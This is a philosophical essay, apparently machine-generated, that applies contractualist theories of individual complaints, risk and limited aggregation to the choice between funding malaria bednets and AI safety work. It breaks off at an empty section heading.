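# When the Risk of Being Killed by AI Becomes a Serious Personal Claim: Probability, Timing and Age

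## Individual complaints and the risk of being killed by AI

A donor with a fixed sum can buy bednets, which protect sleeping children from malarial mosquitoes, or fund AI safety, the research and policy work meant to stop advanced AI from causing mass deaths. A large enough order of nets will almost certainly save some children's lives. The safety work may achieve nothing, but if it helps, it will slightly lower the chance that AI systems kill a large part of humanity, and so nearly everyone's risk of an early death, including the donor's and the children's.

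Philosophers disagree about how to rank these two gifts, and much of the disagreement is about whether to add up benefits and harms to different people. Those who accept full aggregation, as utilitarians do, think it always makes sense to do so. On that view, a gift that cut everyone's chance of death by one in a million would be worth about 8,000 lives, since some eight billion people would benefit. Other philosophers reject this kind of addition because they think that whoever chooses between two options must be able to justify the choice to each person who stands to lose, one at a time. Without the gift, each person loses a one-in-a-million chance of living on, which looks very small next to a child's death from malaria.

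Rethink Priorities, which researches how to spend charitable money well, published *If contractualism, then AMF*, an essay on the choice between funding the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) and funding work to prevent human extinction. The essay asks the reader to imagine defending the extinction work to a very poor person whose child may die without AMF's help. The same challenge applies to work on AI risk, but the answer may depend on how dangerous AI is and how soon the danger comes.

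### Scanlon's contractualism

The best-known theory that considers each person's claims separately is contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Under his test, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, the test rests on the idea that people can weigh reasons, and that we respect this capacity by treating them only in ways we could justify to them.

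Scanlon limits the grounds on which anyone may reject a principle. The grounds must be personal, meaning that they concern the objector's own well-being, claims or status. Five people therefore cannot combine their personal reasons into one larger reason that belongs to none of them. An objector must also consider how the alternatives would affect others. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) illustrates both limits with a choice between killing a man called Bob and leaving ten million people in slight discomfort. Each of the ten million has a weak reason to favour the killing, and Bob has a very strong reason against it. Because Bob's reason is compared with each person's reason separately, the number of people in discomfort makes no difference.

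Philosophers call an objection of this sort a complaint, or sometimes a claim. A complaint belongs to one person, and it is stronger the more that person stands to lose from the option. Comparing one person's complaint with one other person's is called pairwise comparison.

Scanlon's own example is the Transmitter Room. Equipment at a television station has fallen on Jones's arm, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. His rescuers can free him only by switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match, which has a large audience and will not be over for an hour. Waiting will not make the injury worse. If one adds up the viewers' annoyance, enough viewers will outweigh Jones. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should free him at once, because no viewer stands to lose anything comparable to what he is going through.

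Not everyone shares the intuition that Jones should be saved. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, reprinted the passage about Jones during that year's tournament and judged that it failed as an appeal to common moral conviction. A reader of his post objected that the rescuers would be saving Jones from a harm, while the viewers would merely miss a benefit, so people might prefer to save Jones because of that difference and not because they object to adding up the viewers' interests. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it weakens the theory less, because most people also refuse to let headaches outweigh a death, and a headache is a harm.

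### Which complaints count

Strictly applied, pairwise comparison leads to non-aggregation, the view that the strongest individual complaint prevails however many weaker ones oppose it. Many who side with Jones are unwilling to go that far. *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2015) reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. It asked whether there is any number of people whom one should save from paraplegia rather than save one young adult's life, and whether there is any number whom one should spare a mild one-day headache rather than save that life. About 64 per cent answered yes for paraplegia and no for headaches. Some 31 per cent answered no to both, in line with non-aggregation, and only 4 per cent answered yes to both, as full aggregation requires. Voorhoeve admits that the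 sample is far from representative, and people who care about this dispute were probably the most likely to reply.

The majority view is limited aggregation, on which many weaker complaints can together outweigh a stronger one, but only if each is close enough to it in strength. Complaints that are close enough are called relevant. In *The Relevance View*, Mann (2026) gives the example that a million broken fingers may outweigh one broken arm, while a million mild headaches may not outweigh one life. Scanlon allowed in 1998 that lesser harms can be relevant to greater ones, though Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, remarks that Scanlon would have trouble fitting this into the rest of his theory.

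In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) gives the most exact version, called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Under this principle, we disregard any complaint that is too weak compared with the strongest complaint on the other side, add up the remaining complaints on each side, weighted by strength, and satisfy the side with the larger total. A complaint's strength depends on how much the person would gain from help and how badly off they would be without it.

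The answer then depends on which complaints are too weak to count. Voorhoeve imagines that the person with the weaker complaint holds the resources herself and must choose between her own need and the stranger's. Her complaint is relevant if she could favour herself without doing wrong. She may save herself from paraplegia while a stranger dies, but she may not let the stranger die to cure her own headache. Voorhoeve works this out only for harms that are certain. Applying it to AI would require asking how small a reduction in her own risk of death a person may secure while a stranger's child dies, and the headache and paraplegia cases don't settle this.

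Tomlin found a further problem, which arises when people on the same side have complaints of different strengths, as they do when a danger threatens both infants and ninety-year-olds. Suppose one group contains a dying man and people with mild impairments, and the rival group contains people with severe impairments and others with mild ones. If a complaint counts whenever it is close in strength to the strongest one opposing it, the mild impairments in the dying man's group count because they compete with severe impairments, while identical impairments in the other group do not count because they compete with a death. Measuring every complaint against the strongest one in either group avoids this result, but Tomlin argues that it leads to other verdicts just as hard to accept.

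Numbers can matter even to someone who refuses to add up different people's complaints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes six swimmers trapped by the tide, five on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard who can reach only one rock. All six have the same complaint. Scanlon argues that a lifeguard who tossed a coin would be treating the rock with five swimmers as if it held one, and any of the extra swimmers could object to being ignored. The argument has critics, but if it holds, it matters a good deal for the donor, because AI and malaria both threaten people with death. If a living person's complaint about AI ever equalled the child's, billions of others would have roughly the same complaint, and their numbers would decide the matter.

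### Before and after the outcome

Nets and safety work both reduce people's risk of death, so a theory of complaints needs a rule for risk. Contractualists have proposed two, and a case from Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* shows how they differ. Doctors know that exactly one of a million people will die of a disease, but they cannot find out who. A pill would remove the danger but make everyone who takes it nauseous, and for each person the nausea is worse than a one-in-a-million chance of death.

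The ex ante view assesses complaints by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. On this view, everyone has a complaint against the pill and nobody has a stronger one in its favour. The ex post view assesses complaints by the harms people would end up suffering, whoever they turn out to be. On this view, someone would die if the pill were withheld, and that person's complaint is stronger than any complaint about nausea.

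Both rules have awkward results. The ex ante rule lets a person die when a pill would have saved them. The ex post rule, as Endörfer explains, seems to forbid air travel, because falling debris is bound to maim somebody on the ground eventually, and that injury is worse than any passenger's lost trip. Scanlon defended the ex post rule in 1998, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and most other contractualists have since moved to the ex ante rule or a mixture of the two. Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that they should return to the ex post rule.

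Nobody knows whether an AI catastrophe, unlike the disease, will kill anyone. To work out how the ex post rule should treat uncertain harm, Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, imagines forty million Californians, each under a gun with an independent one-in-forty-million chance of firing. The chance that at least one person dies is about 63 per cent. He thinks the ex post rule should discount the complaint of the worst-off Californian, whoever that is, to a 63 per cent chance of death. That complaint is still vastly stronger than the ex ante complaint of any particular Californian.

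The gap arises because the guns fire independently, and Curran shows what happens when risks are not independent. Suppose 100 million people each face a 0.005 per cent risk of death. If the risks are independent, about 5,000 people will die, and whoever removes the risk can be sure of saving lives. If the risks are perfectly correlated, there is a 0.005 per cent chance that all 100 million people die, and otherwise nobody does. Each ex post complaint then shrinks to a 0.005 per cent chance of death, the same as the ex ante complaint. Curran puts rogue AI in this second class, with asteroids and supervolcanoes.

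The ex ante and ex post rules agree exactly only when the catastrophe kills everyone. Suppose an AI disaster would kill one person in ten, nobody can tell beforehand who would die, and a programme lowers the chance of the disaster by one percentage point. Ex ante, each person's risk of death falls by a tenth of a point. Ex post, the people who would have died get the full one-point reduction, so their complaint is ten times as strong. The choice of rule therefore matters to anyone who expects AI to kill many people but leave most alive.

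### Exposure and risk reduction

Exposure is a person's total chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, allowing for the chance that something else kills them first. Risk reduction is the amount by which a particular action lowers one person's chance of death. A complaint against a donor who buys bednets instead of reducing AI risk depends on risk reduction, because the complaint is about the difference the donation would have made. High exposure therefore doesn't by itself give someone a powerful complaint.

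Suppose a woman of thirty has a 10 per cent risk of being killed by AI, and a programme would reduce it to 9.99 per cent. If a donor spends the money elsewhere, she loses a one in 10,000 chance of avoiding that death. She would have faced the remaining 9.99 per cent anyway, so she may have a serious complaint about it against whoever is building the dangerous systems, but not against the donor. Now suppose a man has a 0.5 per cent risk of dying from a disease, and a vaccine would eliminate that risk. Although his risk is a twentieth of hers, his complaint against a donor who withholds the vaccine is fifty times stronger. According to Rethink Priorities, one chance in 10,000 is also a common assumption about what efforts against extinction achieve, and a single donor would normally pay for only part of such an effort.

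A risk reduction can be tiny because the danger is rare or because the remedy is weak. Curran describes a volcano that has a 0.05 per cent chance of destroying a city and that engineers can make completely safe. A far-future catastrophe, by contrast, might be very likely but almost impossible to prevent. The two cases can be equivalent ex ante, but Curran argues that they differ ex post, because over a long enough period some volcano will erupt and the engineering will have saved people, whereas an unreliable remedy does not become reliable with time. The doubt about AI safety work is largely about the remedy, since it is hard to measure how much any given project lowers the danger.

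The same subtraction applies to the nets. Most children who sleep under one would have survived without it, and Rethink Priorities concede that any one child's chance of dying from malaria may be very low. A child's ex ante complaint is therefore about losing a reduction in risk, which is much less than a certain death, though they think it is still large enough to support the case for nets. Ex post, the case for nets looks stronger, because malaria deaths do not all happen or fail to happen together, so a large distribution is nearly sure to save somebody.

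### What the strength of a complaint depends on

The strength of a living person's complaint about AI safety depends on four quantities. The first is the probability that AI will kill once AI capable of it exists. The second is the arrival date, the year in which such AI appears, because nobody can die in a catastrophe that comes after their death. The third is the person's age, because an older person is less likely to live until the arrival date and would have fewer years left to lose. If dangerous AI appears in 2080, a child who is five in 2026 will be 59, and someone who is eighty in 2026 will almost certainly be dead. The fourth is how much the action in question lowers the person's chance of death. If it doesn't lower that chance, the person has no complaint against a donor, however great their risk.

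All of this concerns people who are already alive. Much of the usual case for preventing extinction rests on the far greater number of people who might live later, and their claims raise problems that better forecasts would not solve. Present choices affect who will ever be born, which creates the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example of Derek Parfit's in which Mary has a baby in winter because it is more convenient, although a medical condition means that a winter baby will have serious ailments. The child's life is still worth living, and a different child would have been born if she had waited, so it is hard to say who has a complaint. Extinction makes the problem worse, because no later people would exist to complain.

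Rethink Priorities add that even if merely possible people have complaints, the chance that any particular one of them will exist is minuscule. Curran grants future people the same standing as living ones but still finds their complaints very weak, because present action has so little influence on the far future. The woman of thirty is in a different position because she exists whatever the donor does, and any AI catastrophe that threatens her has to come within about seventy years.

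## The case for putting global health aid first

A donor who chooses bednets over AI safety has to justify the choice to living people whom AI may kill, as well as to people not yet born. The fullest defences of the choice are a Rethink Priorities essay by Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator, and a chapter by the philosopher Emma Curran in *Essays on Longtermism*. Both mainly argue against longtermism, which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe in the same volume as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. An argument against spending on people thousands of years away may be weaker against spending to prevent a danger that could arrive within decades.

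### From certain harms to chances of death

Rethink Priorities' argument has three steps. The first is that, among harms that are certain to happen unless someone steps in, contractualists should prevent a few grave ones before any number of tiny ones. The rescue of Jones from the transmitter supports this claim more strongly than it first seems to, because his rescuers stop the viewers from watching the match, and causing a small harm is usually harder to justify than failing to prevent one. If it is permissible to cause small harms to save Jones, it is surely permissible to leave small harms unprevented to save someone in his position.

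This leaves some room for the number of people to matter. Suppose a rescuer can save either Nora from death or some other people from permanent paraplegia. If only one person faces paraplegia, the rescuer should save Nora. If a second person faces it too, she can object to the rescuer deciding exactly as before, just as the extra swimmers could object to the lifeguard's coin toss. Her presence has to make some difference, perhaps by replacing Nora's certain rescue with a lottery weighted heavily in Nora's favour. Rethink Priorities think that if the group keeps growing, the rescuer will eventually have to save it instead of Nora. No number of papercuts would have this effect, because a papercut is too minor compared with a death to count at all.

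The second step replaces certain harms with chances of harm. Amy has a 0.5 probability of dying within the next hour, and 200 other people each have a probability of 0.01. A rescuer can remove Amy's risk or everyone else's. Rethink Priorities conclude that Amy's complaint probably takes priority, because it compares with each of the others' roughly as Jones's compares with a football viewer's. They do not think the higher probability must always take priority, since a contractualist could still help 1,000 people at 0.49 instead of one person at 0.5.

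Most of the argument depends on this step, and the comparison with football viewers is open to doubt. A viewer loses only a few minutes of a match, whereas each of the 200 might die. The expected number of deaths is two among the 200 and 0.5 for Amy. If the 200 people's risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them dies is about 87 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for Amy. The ex post rule therefore favours the 200, even without adding up complaints, and only the ex ante rule favours Amy.

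Rethink Priorities judge complaints that way for a reason they take from the philosopher Johann Frick. A vaccination campaign can be in everyone's interest beforehand even though it is all but certain to harm a few people, and ex post those few seem to have a legitimate complaint against it. Heikkinen (2022) simplifies another of Frick's cases in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*. A million children will die without a vaccine. One vaccine will fail to protect 10,000 of them, and nobody knows which. The other protects everyone from the disease but kills 10,000 children who carry a known gene. The two vaccines are equally acceptable under the ex post rule, since 10,000 children die either way, but the second is wrong under the ex ante rule because it sends identifiable children to certain death.

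Taken strictly, this concern for identifiable people would require a rescuer to save one known person before any number of people whom nobody can name in advance. Heikkinen explains that Frick avoids this result by treating the strongest complaint as only part of what makes an act right. Heikkinen therefore ranks cash grants to poor households above AI research only if the research does not have overwhelmingly higher expected value. That condition may fail if everyone alive is in danger, since lowering eight billion people's risk of death by one in 10,000 saves 800,000 lives on average.

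The same concern may count against the nets. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' essay describes Mary, who has a rare disease that will almost certainly kill her and that costs about a billion dollars to cure, and argues that contractualism leads to very different answers from AMF. No child who might receive a net has an ex ante complaint as strong as Mary's. The example is a stronger objection to the essay's title than to its ranking of nets above extinction work, because Mary's complaint is also stronger than that of anyone with a slight risk of dying in a catastrophe.

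The third step applies the lesson of Amy's case to the donor. Rethink Priorities liken buying nets to giving them to people picked at random from a region, which lowers the risk of death for everyone there, even if only by a fairly small amount. Work against extinction lowers the risk for every person alive, but by an amount they consider tiny in comparison, so they rank the nets first.

### The concession on AI

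Rethink Priorities acknowledge that the third step depends on numbers, and that many people think AI is far more dangerous than asteroids. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates the risk of extinction from an asteroid at one in a million and the risk from the worst human-made threat other than AI at one in 30. They concede that if extinction from AI is probable enough and a donor can reduce its probability enough, work to do so "clearly beats global poverty work even given contractualism".

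They attach several caveats. The danger has to be high enough within the lifetimes of people now alive, because merely possible people have such weak complaints. The benefit also depends on how much the work reduces the risk, and the usual figure of one in 10,000, or one basis point, makes the benefit much smaller. There is also massive disagreement, they note, about the odds of extinction from AI in the next several decades, and many estimates are quite low. They say some people may hold views on which AI work wins, but they doubt that most do. This doubt is about what people believe, so a reader who accepts the whole theory but thinks extinction is more likely can reach the opposite ranking.

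The figure of one basis point could mean that the work lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points, so that a 10 per cent risk becomes 9.99 per cent. It could also mean that the work removes one ten-thousandth of whatever risk there is, which would leave 9.999 per cent. Rethink Priorities' phrase "multiplying through" suggests the second reading. For someone with a 10 per cent risk, the first reading makes her complaint ten times as strong.

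They don't give a break-even point, the level of risk at which the two gifts would rank equally. To find one, they would need to know how much a donation to AI safety lowers one living person's risk of death, and how much a donation for nets lowers one child's. For the child, they say only that the probability of making a difference is quite high. But the ex post rule is the one that uses the probability that the donation saves some child or other. The ex ante rule, which they adopt, uses the change in each child's own risk, and people disagree about how much one net lowers it. Their confidence in the nets therefore depends on the ex post rule, which they set aside.

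Their discussion of fates worse than death suggests that even a calculation favouring AI safety might not persuade them. They find it plausible that a person whose risk of fifty years' torture could fall from 0.0002 to 0.0001 has a stronger complaint than someone whose risk of dying now could fall from 0.2 to 0.1. Yet they do not think contractualists should follow expected value when probabilities are extremely small. The donor has to be able to justify the choice to the child who catches malaria, and a slight reduction in someone else's remote risk is a strained justification. On this reasoning, a reduction in AI risk below some threshold does not count at all. If so, the same threshold applies to bed nets, and a child whose own risk barely falls would have no ex ante complaint either.

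### Curran's argument about shared risk

Curran argues that the ex post rule does not favour AI safety over nets, even though it favours the 200 people over Amy. Her case Chancy Treatment involves the 100 million people who each face a 0.005 per cent risk of a fatal disease, and one man, Arthur, who already has it. An inexpensive pill would remove each person's risk, and an expensive treatment is 99.999 per cent certain to cure Arthur. There is money for the pills or for Arthur's treatment, but not for both.

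Ex ante, Arthur would lose almost a whole life, while each of the others would lose a 1 in 20,000 chance of avoiding the disease, so Arthur's complaint is much stronger. The ex post rule gives the opposite answer if the risks are independent, because about 5,000 people will then die without the pills. Each of them has a complaint as strong as Arthur's, and when complaints are equal, the rule favors the larger group.

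Curran then changes the case so that the disease strikes either all 100 million people or none of them. The average number of deaths is still 5,000, but no possible outcome has 5,000 deaths. As with any fully shared risk, the ex post complaint of each person at risk from the disease is now only as strong as their ex ante one, and Arthur's complaint is stronger than any of theirs. If the donor buys the pills anyway, there is a 19,999 in 20,000 chance that Arthur dies and the pills save nobody.

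This reasoning goes back to Curran's working paper *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (2022), revised as *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025). In her example, a philanthropist can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research that would halve a country's one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe. The country has 100 million people, so the research saves fifty lives on average. Curran asks what the philanthropist could tell the ten patients. If each person's risk were independent, he could say that about fifty other people would die without the research. But the risk is shared, so he is almost certain that nobody would die if he didn't fund the research.

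Some philosophers reject this difference between independent and shared risks. Zameska reports that they want the ex post rule to respect Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss, the principle that two choices with the same expected number of deaths deserve the same treatment. Curran replies that an average matters only as a guide to what we can expect to happen, and that it is a bad guide when deaths come all together or not at all. Her reply explains why the philanthropist has no justification to offer the ten. It also implies, uncomfortably, that people have weaker complaints against a danger that would kill everyone at once than against one that causes the same average number of deaths separately.

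Those who accept limited aggregation might say that even heavily discounted complaints can add up. Curran responds by applying to risk the test that Voorhoeve used for headaches and paraplegia, under which a complaint counts only if the person who has it could put herself first without doing wrong. In one example, Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road. Nobody else is near, and if he crosses, there is a very small chance that a vehicle he cannot see will kill him. Curran expects most people to agree that he must cross. A tiny risk of death therefore doesn't count against a large one, just as a headache doesn't count against a death.

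The answer depends on how dangerous the road is. If Harry had one chance in ten of dying, few people would blame him for staying where he was. So the test rules out the philanthropist's five-in-ten-million reduction in AI risk, but not every reduction. It also doesn't clearly support Amy, because it is hard to say whether someone must accept one chance in 100 of dying to remove another person's 50 per cent risk.

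There is also a dispute over when to discount for improbability. One method first compares how serious the harms are, and a death from AI is obviously as serious as a death from illness. It then adds up the complaints and only afterward discounts the total for improbability. This method would strongly favor AI safety, but Curran objects that it would forbid almost any risk. Suppose a new flight path would save many passengers a lot of time but expose the only inhabitant of a remote island to a tiny chance of being killed by a falling plane. If his possible death counts in full at the first stage, the passengers' convenience becomes irrelevant, and no airline may use the route. The philosopher Tomi Francis has proposed a rival treatment of risk that gives more weight to small risks spread over many people.

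### Does the view forbid disaster preparedness?

If Curran is right, governments may have to give up some ordinary precautions. In her case Natural Disaster, a volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of destroying a city of ten million people, and the engineering that would make the city safe is expensive. In another city, Donald will die of an illness unless he gets an expensive treatment, and there is not enough money for both. The engineering would save 5,000 lives on average, but the people in the city live or die together, so Donald has the stronger complaint on either rule. Curran admits that this is "a hard bullet for the contractualist to bite", because protecting the city looks like something a government has a duty to do.

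Her main answer is that we should judge whole programmes of action. She compares a single project to a ticket in a lottery that will save 100,000 people if the ticket wins. If a donor can either save one life or take one ticket, the donor should expect the ticket to save nobody, so the one life comes first. If the donor can instead either save many lives or take one ticket in each of equally many lotteries, then with enough lotteries the donor can expect to win at least one. The 100,000 people who would otherwise have died then have complaints that need hardly any discount. A country that protects hundreds of towns against floods, eruptions and earthquakes is in this position, even if most of the individual projects never save anyone.

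A donor must enter many lotteries to be confident of winning one. If each has 1,000 tickets, a donor who buys one ticket in each of 1,000 lotteries has about a 63 per cent chance of winning at least once, and it takes about 4,600 lotteries to reach 99 per cent. Curran thinks that, for this reason, the answer does not also defend work against far-future catastrophes. If each project lowered the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, a programme would need millions of projects before anyone could be confident that it would save a life.

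She finds two faults in her own answer. The first is that a programme with a 70 per cent chance of saving lives seems well worth having, yet a complaint discounted by 30 per cent is still weaker than Donald's. She suggests that contractualists who accept limited aggregation could let complaints of that strength add up. The second is that her answer could justify a useless project because it is part of a good programme. If a flood-defence programme is nearly certain to save lives, it will still be nearly certain to do so after someone adds a project that does nothing, provided that the addition does no harm and takes nothing important from anyone else.

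Because of these faults, Curran offers another defence, in which she considers each project separately and examines why its chance of saving lives is low. She contrasts the volcano, a rare danger that engineers can remove, with the far-future catastrophe, which may be likely but which nobody can reliably prevent. Given enough time, the engineers can expect to save people, so their project is justifiable on its own.

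### When the people at risk are already alive

Curran's arithmetic applies unchanged to a woman of thirty who may die in an AI catastrophe at fifty. In Curran's example, the philanthropist's AI research concerns a catastrophe within the citizens' own lifetimes, and the discounting does not depend on the date. A living person's complaint depends on how much the donation lowers the chance of catastrophe.

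Her reason for expecting that amount to be tiny applies less well to AI safety. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, she responds to the objection that some dangers facing future people are large by arguing that this makes little difference, because we have so little control over the very far future. But in her chapter on future people's complaints, she allows that we can perhaps make reasonable estimates of what our actions will do over a few decades or a hundred years. Anyone using her argument against AI safety therefore needs separate evidence that the work achieves little. *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, which reaches a similar verdict on longtermism, also gives weight to the probability that an intervention makes a difference, and for AI safety that probability has little to do with how far in the future the beneficiaries are.

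An AI catastrophe doesn't exactly fit either of Curran's two patterns. The volcano disaster is unlikely and has a reliable remedy, whereas an AI catastrophe may be likely and its remedy doubtful. If the engineers stay away, the chance of survival for each resident near the volcano falls by 1 in 2,000. Suppose a man has a 10 per cent risk of being killed by AI. If safety work would remove a thousandth of that risk, his chance of survival falls by only 1 in 10,000 when the donor spends the money elsewhere, so his complaint is weaker than the resident's. If it would remove a tenth, his chance falls by 1 in 100, and his complaint is twenty times as strong as the resident's. The probability of the catastrophe limits how strong his complaint can be, and within that limit its strength depends on how much of the risk safety work would remove.

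That ceiling limits how much Curran's answer about programmes can help AI safety. Many safety projects work against the same danger. Together they can lower each living person's risk by more than any single project could, but by no more than the total risk from that danger. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, even a programme that eliminated it would have a 90 per cent chance of saving nobody. Considering a longer period does not help as it does with the volcano, because the people now alive will die of other causes in the meantime. Under the ex post rule with no aggregation, a large order of nets, which is nearly sure to save somebody, takes priority unless catastrophe is close to certain and the safety programme can prevent it.

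Limited aggregation gives a different result if the catastrophe is likely and soon. Harry could refuse to cross the road if his risk of being killed were one in ten, so a programme that lowered everyone's risk by ten percentage points would give each living person a complaint that counts. Eight billion such complaints would outweigh those of all the children whom the nets could save. If the risk were one in 10,000, Harry would probably have to cross, and then even billions of complaints about a risk that small would not count. Curran notes that the complaints of people who already face a large risk may deserve somewhat more weight because their prospects are so bad, but she leaves the question open.

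The concession by Rethink Priorities matters most under the ex ante rule, where the child's complaint is only as strong as the reduction in her own risk. Doubling spending on nets protects more children without strengthening any child's complaint, whereas doubling spending on effective safety work lowers everyone's risk further. A government or foundation choosing between whole programmes may therefore have a better case for AI safety than a private donor with a modest sum. A donor can make the same case only by treating the gift as part of the programme, and then Curran's worry about useless projects applies, because a poor safety project would get credit for what the good ones achieve.

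The child who might receive a bed net is also at risk of being killed by AI. If an AI safety programme would lower her risk of death by more than the net would, and either death would be equally bad for her, she is better off with the safety programme. The donor could then justify this choice to her or her mother on the grounds that it improves her own prospects more.

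## The case for letting small risks to everyone count

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, argues that tiny reductions in many people's risk of death can compete with a nearly certain death. Rethink Priorities and Curran both hold that such reductions are too slight to compete, however many people benefit. Francis accepts limited aggregation, so he agrees that no number of headaches outweighs a death. But he thinks a complaint about a small risk of death deserves different treatment from a complaint about a headache, because the person at risk may die.

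In his main case, Deaths vs Risks of Death, eight million New Yorkers face a one-in-10,000 chance of all dying, and 100 Texans are certain to die. A rescuer who knows all of them by name can either remove the danger to New York or save the Texans. Removing the danger saves 800 lives on average, so full aggregation favours New York, while non-aggregation presumably favours the Texans. Under limited aggregation, the answer depends on whether a New Yorker's complaint is relevant to a Texan's. The usual versions of the ex ante and ex post rules both exclude it. Ex ante, each New Yorker would lose only a one-in-10,000 chance of survival. Ex post, the New Yorkers live or die together, and almost certainly none of them will die.

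A donor deciding between bednets and AI safety faces a similar choice, as does a government dividing its budget between medical care and preparing for an unlikely pandemic. If the rescuer should protect New York, slightly reducing everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe could outweigh preventing a smaller number of children's deaths.

### One known victim against 800 unknown ones

Francis argues against the ex ante rule with a case he calls Identified vs Statistical Lives. A lottery will pick 800 of the eight million New Yorkers at random, and they will die unless a rescuer steps in. The rescuer could instead save Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Before the draw, each New Yorker has a one-in-10,000 risk of dying, so ex ante Ted's complaint is 10,000 times as strong as any of theirs. If complaints that weak do not count, the rescuer must save Ted and let 800 people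 die.

Francis then raises the numbers. A quintillion people in the Andromeda galaxy enter a lottery that will kill a trillion of them, so each has a one-in-a-million risk of death. The rescuer can either save the trillion or prevent Ted from losing his left hand. Each person's risk seems too small to compete with the certain loss of a hand, so the ex ante rule apparently favours saving the hand. Francis thinks this refutes the rule.

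Johann Frick, whose vaccine cases provide much of the support for the ex ante rule, agrees that numbers like these can decide what we should do. According to Francis, Frick is a pluralist who thinks individual complaints give us only some of our moral reasons, the ones he calls reasons of equity. Others come from the effects of our actions on people's wellbeing, and these can favour the 800 even though equity favours Ted. But if we simply added up wellbeing, enough headaches would outweigh a death, a problem Francis credits to Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk*. Frick accepts that his reasons of wellbeing need some limit. Francis replies that once Frick has worked out when small risks add up and when headaches do not, he will have a complete theory of limited aggregation under risk and will no longer need the reasons of equity.

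This reply is weaker against someone who gives Ted's certain death some extra weight, perhaps enough to put him ahead of two people whom a lottery will pick. That person does need both kinds of reason. Francis allows that a more complicated version of his view could give known victims a limited priority.

Steuwer defends a verdict much like the one about Ted's hand. In his example, a government can avert a disaster in one of two ways. Either a Floridian, Bob Johnson, loses his leg, or forty million Californians are placed under a giant roulette wheel that will kill ten of them. Steuwer would save Bob's leg. Each Californian's risk of death is one in four million, and each would be obliged to call an ambulance for Bob even if it had that same chance of sliding out of control and killing the caller. Since no Californian may put their own safety first, Steuwer argues, none can complain when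 someone else doesn't put it first either. He adds that people who believe in rights already accept that we must sometimes allow a worse outcome rather than wrong one person.

He also thinks that sending someone to certain death is worse than exposing people to a danger that any of them might escape. He cites a story, which its narrator could not vouch for, about a wartime air base where only one plane in four survived its missions. With heavier bomb loads, half the planes could have done the job, but they would not have had the fuel to return. The base rejected this plan even though it would have doubled the pilots' average chance of survival. The story suggests that people will accept more deaths to avoid condemning anyone to certain death, but the base accepted one and a half times as many deaths, not 800 times as many.

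Steuwer and Francis also disagree about whether consistency is a reason to favour known victims. Most people would give all forty million Californians a vaccine that spares them a two-month limp, even if it killed ten of them at random. They would save ten random people rather than Bob's leg, and they would save Bob's leg rather than spare everyone the limp. These three preferences are circular, and Steuwer avoids the circle by rejecting the second. Francis answers that limited aggregation produces such circles even without uncertainty, so this one is no special reason to favour known victims.

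Steuwer thinks that enough unknown victims can justify abandoning a known one, just as a great enough catastrophe can justify overriding someone's rights. This concession matters for AI, though he does not say how many victims it would take.

### Complaints and the company they keep

Francis objects that the ex post rule fails to respect the separateness of persons. Opponents of full aggregation use this phrase for the fact that harms fall on separate people, so nobody suffers the sum of a million headaches. Francis concludes from it that only individuals can have complaints, and that the strength or relevance of a complaint cannot depend on how many other people share it. These requirements are weaker than Scanlon's ban on combining reasons, because they allow us to add up complaints after we have decided which ones count.

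Three lotteries test the rule. In the first, 99 million people each hold one of 100 million tickets, and whoever holds the drawn ticket dies. A rescuer can either stop the lottery or prevent another 99 million people from each breaking a finger. In the second, Ted holds all 99 million tickets. In the third, Bill holds one ticket and nobody else takes part.

When Ted holds the tickets, he has a 99 per cent chance of dying, and Francis assumes that no number of broken fingers can outweigh that. When 99 million people hold one ticket each, the chance that somebody dies is also 99 per cent, so the ex post rule treats the two lotteries alike and disregards the fingers in both. When only Bill takes part, his risk is one in 100 million, and the fingers plainly count. In the United States, about one car trip in ten million ends in a fatal injury, yet nobody thinks it wrong to drive someone with a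 broken finger to hospital.

Bill has one ticket whether he plays alone or with 99 million others. Yet under the ex post rule, the fingers matter only when he plays alone. Francis concludes that the rule makes a complaint's relevance depend on what other complaints there are.

The philosopher Michael Otsuka replies that if the lottery goes ahead, somebody will almost certainly die, and that victim will be a real person with a strong complaint, even though we don't yet know who it is. Francis asks us to suppose that the victim is Bill, and that his ticket would also have lost if he had played alone. If Bill has a strong complaint in both lotteries because his ticket will lose, the theory is useless to a rescuer who cannot know which ticket will lose. If he has a strong complaint only when others play, their presence has strengthened it. The same reasoning applies to every other ticket holder,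 so nobody has the strong complaint.

The argument depends on the requirement that numbers cannot determine whether a complaint is relevant, which Francis calls the crux. Lazar rejects a requirement of this kind. He thinks someone may have to give up saving both her legs if that would spare enough other people the loss of one leg each. Whether morality protects her interest then depends on how many others would lose a leg. Francis responds that without the requirement, it is hard to explain why a million headaches don't add up to more than a death. Lazar explains this without the requirement, arguing that no headache counts against a death because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid her own headache. Someone who finds this explanation sufficient can resist Francis's conclusion.

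### Three kinds of strength

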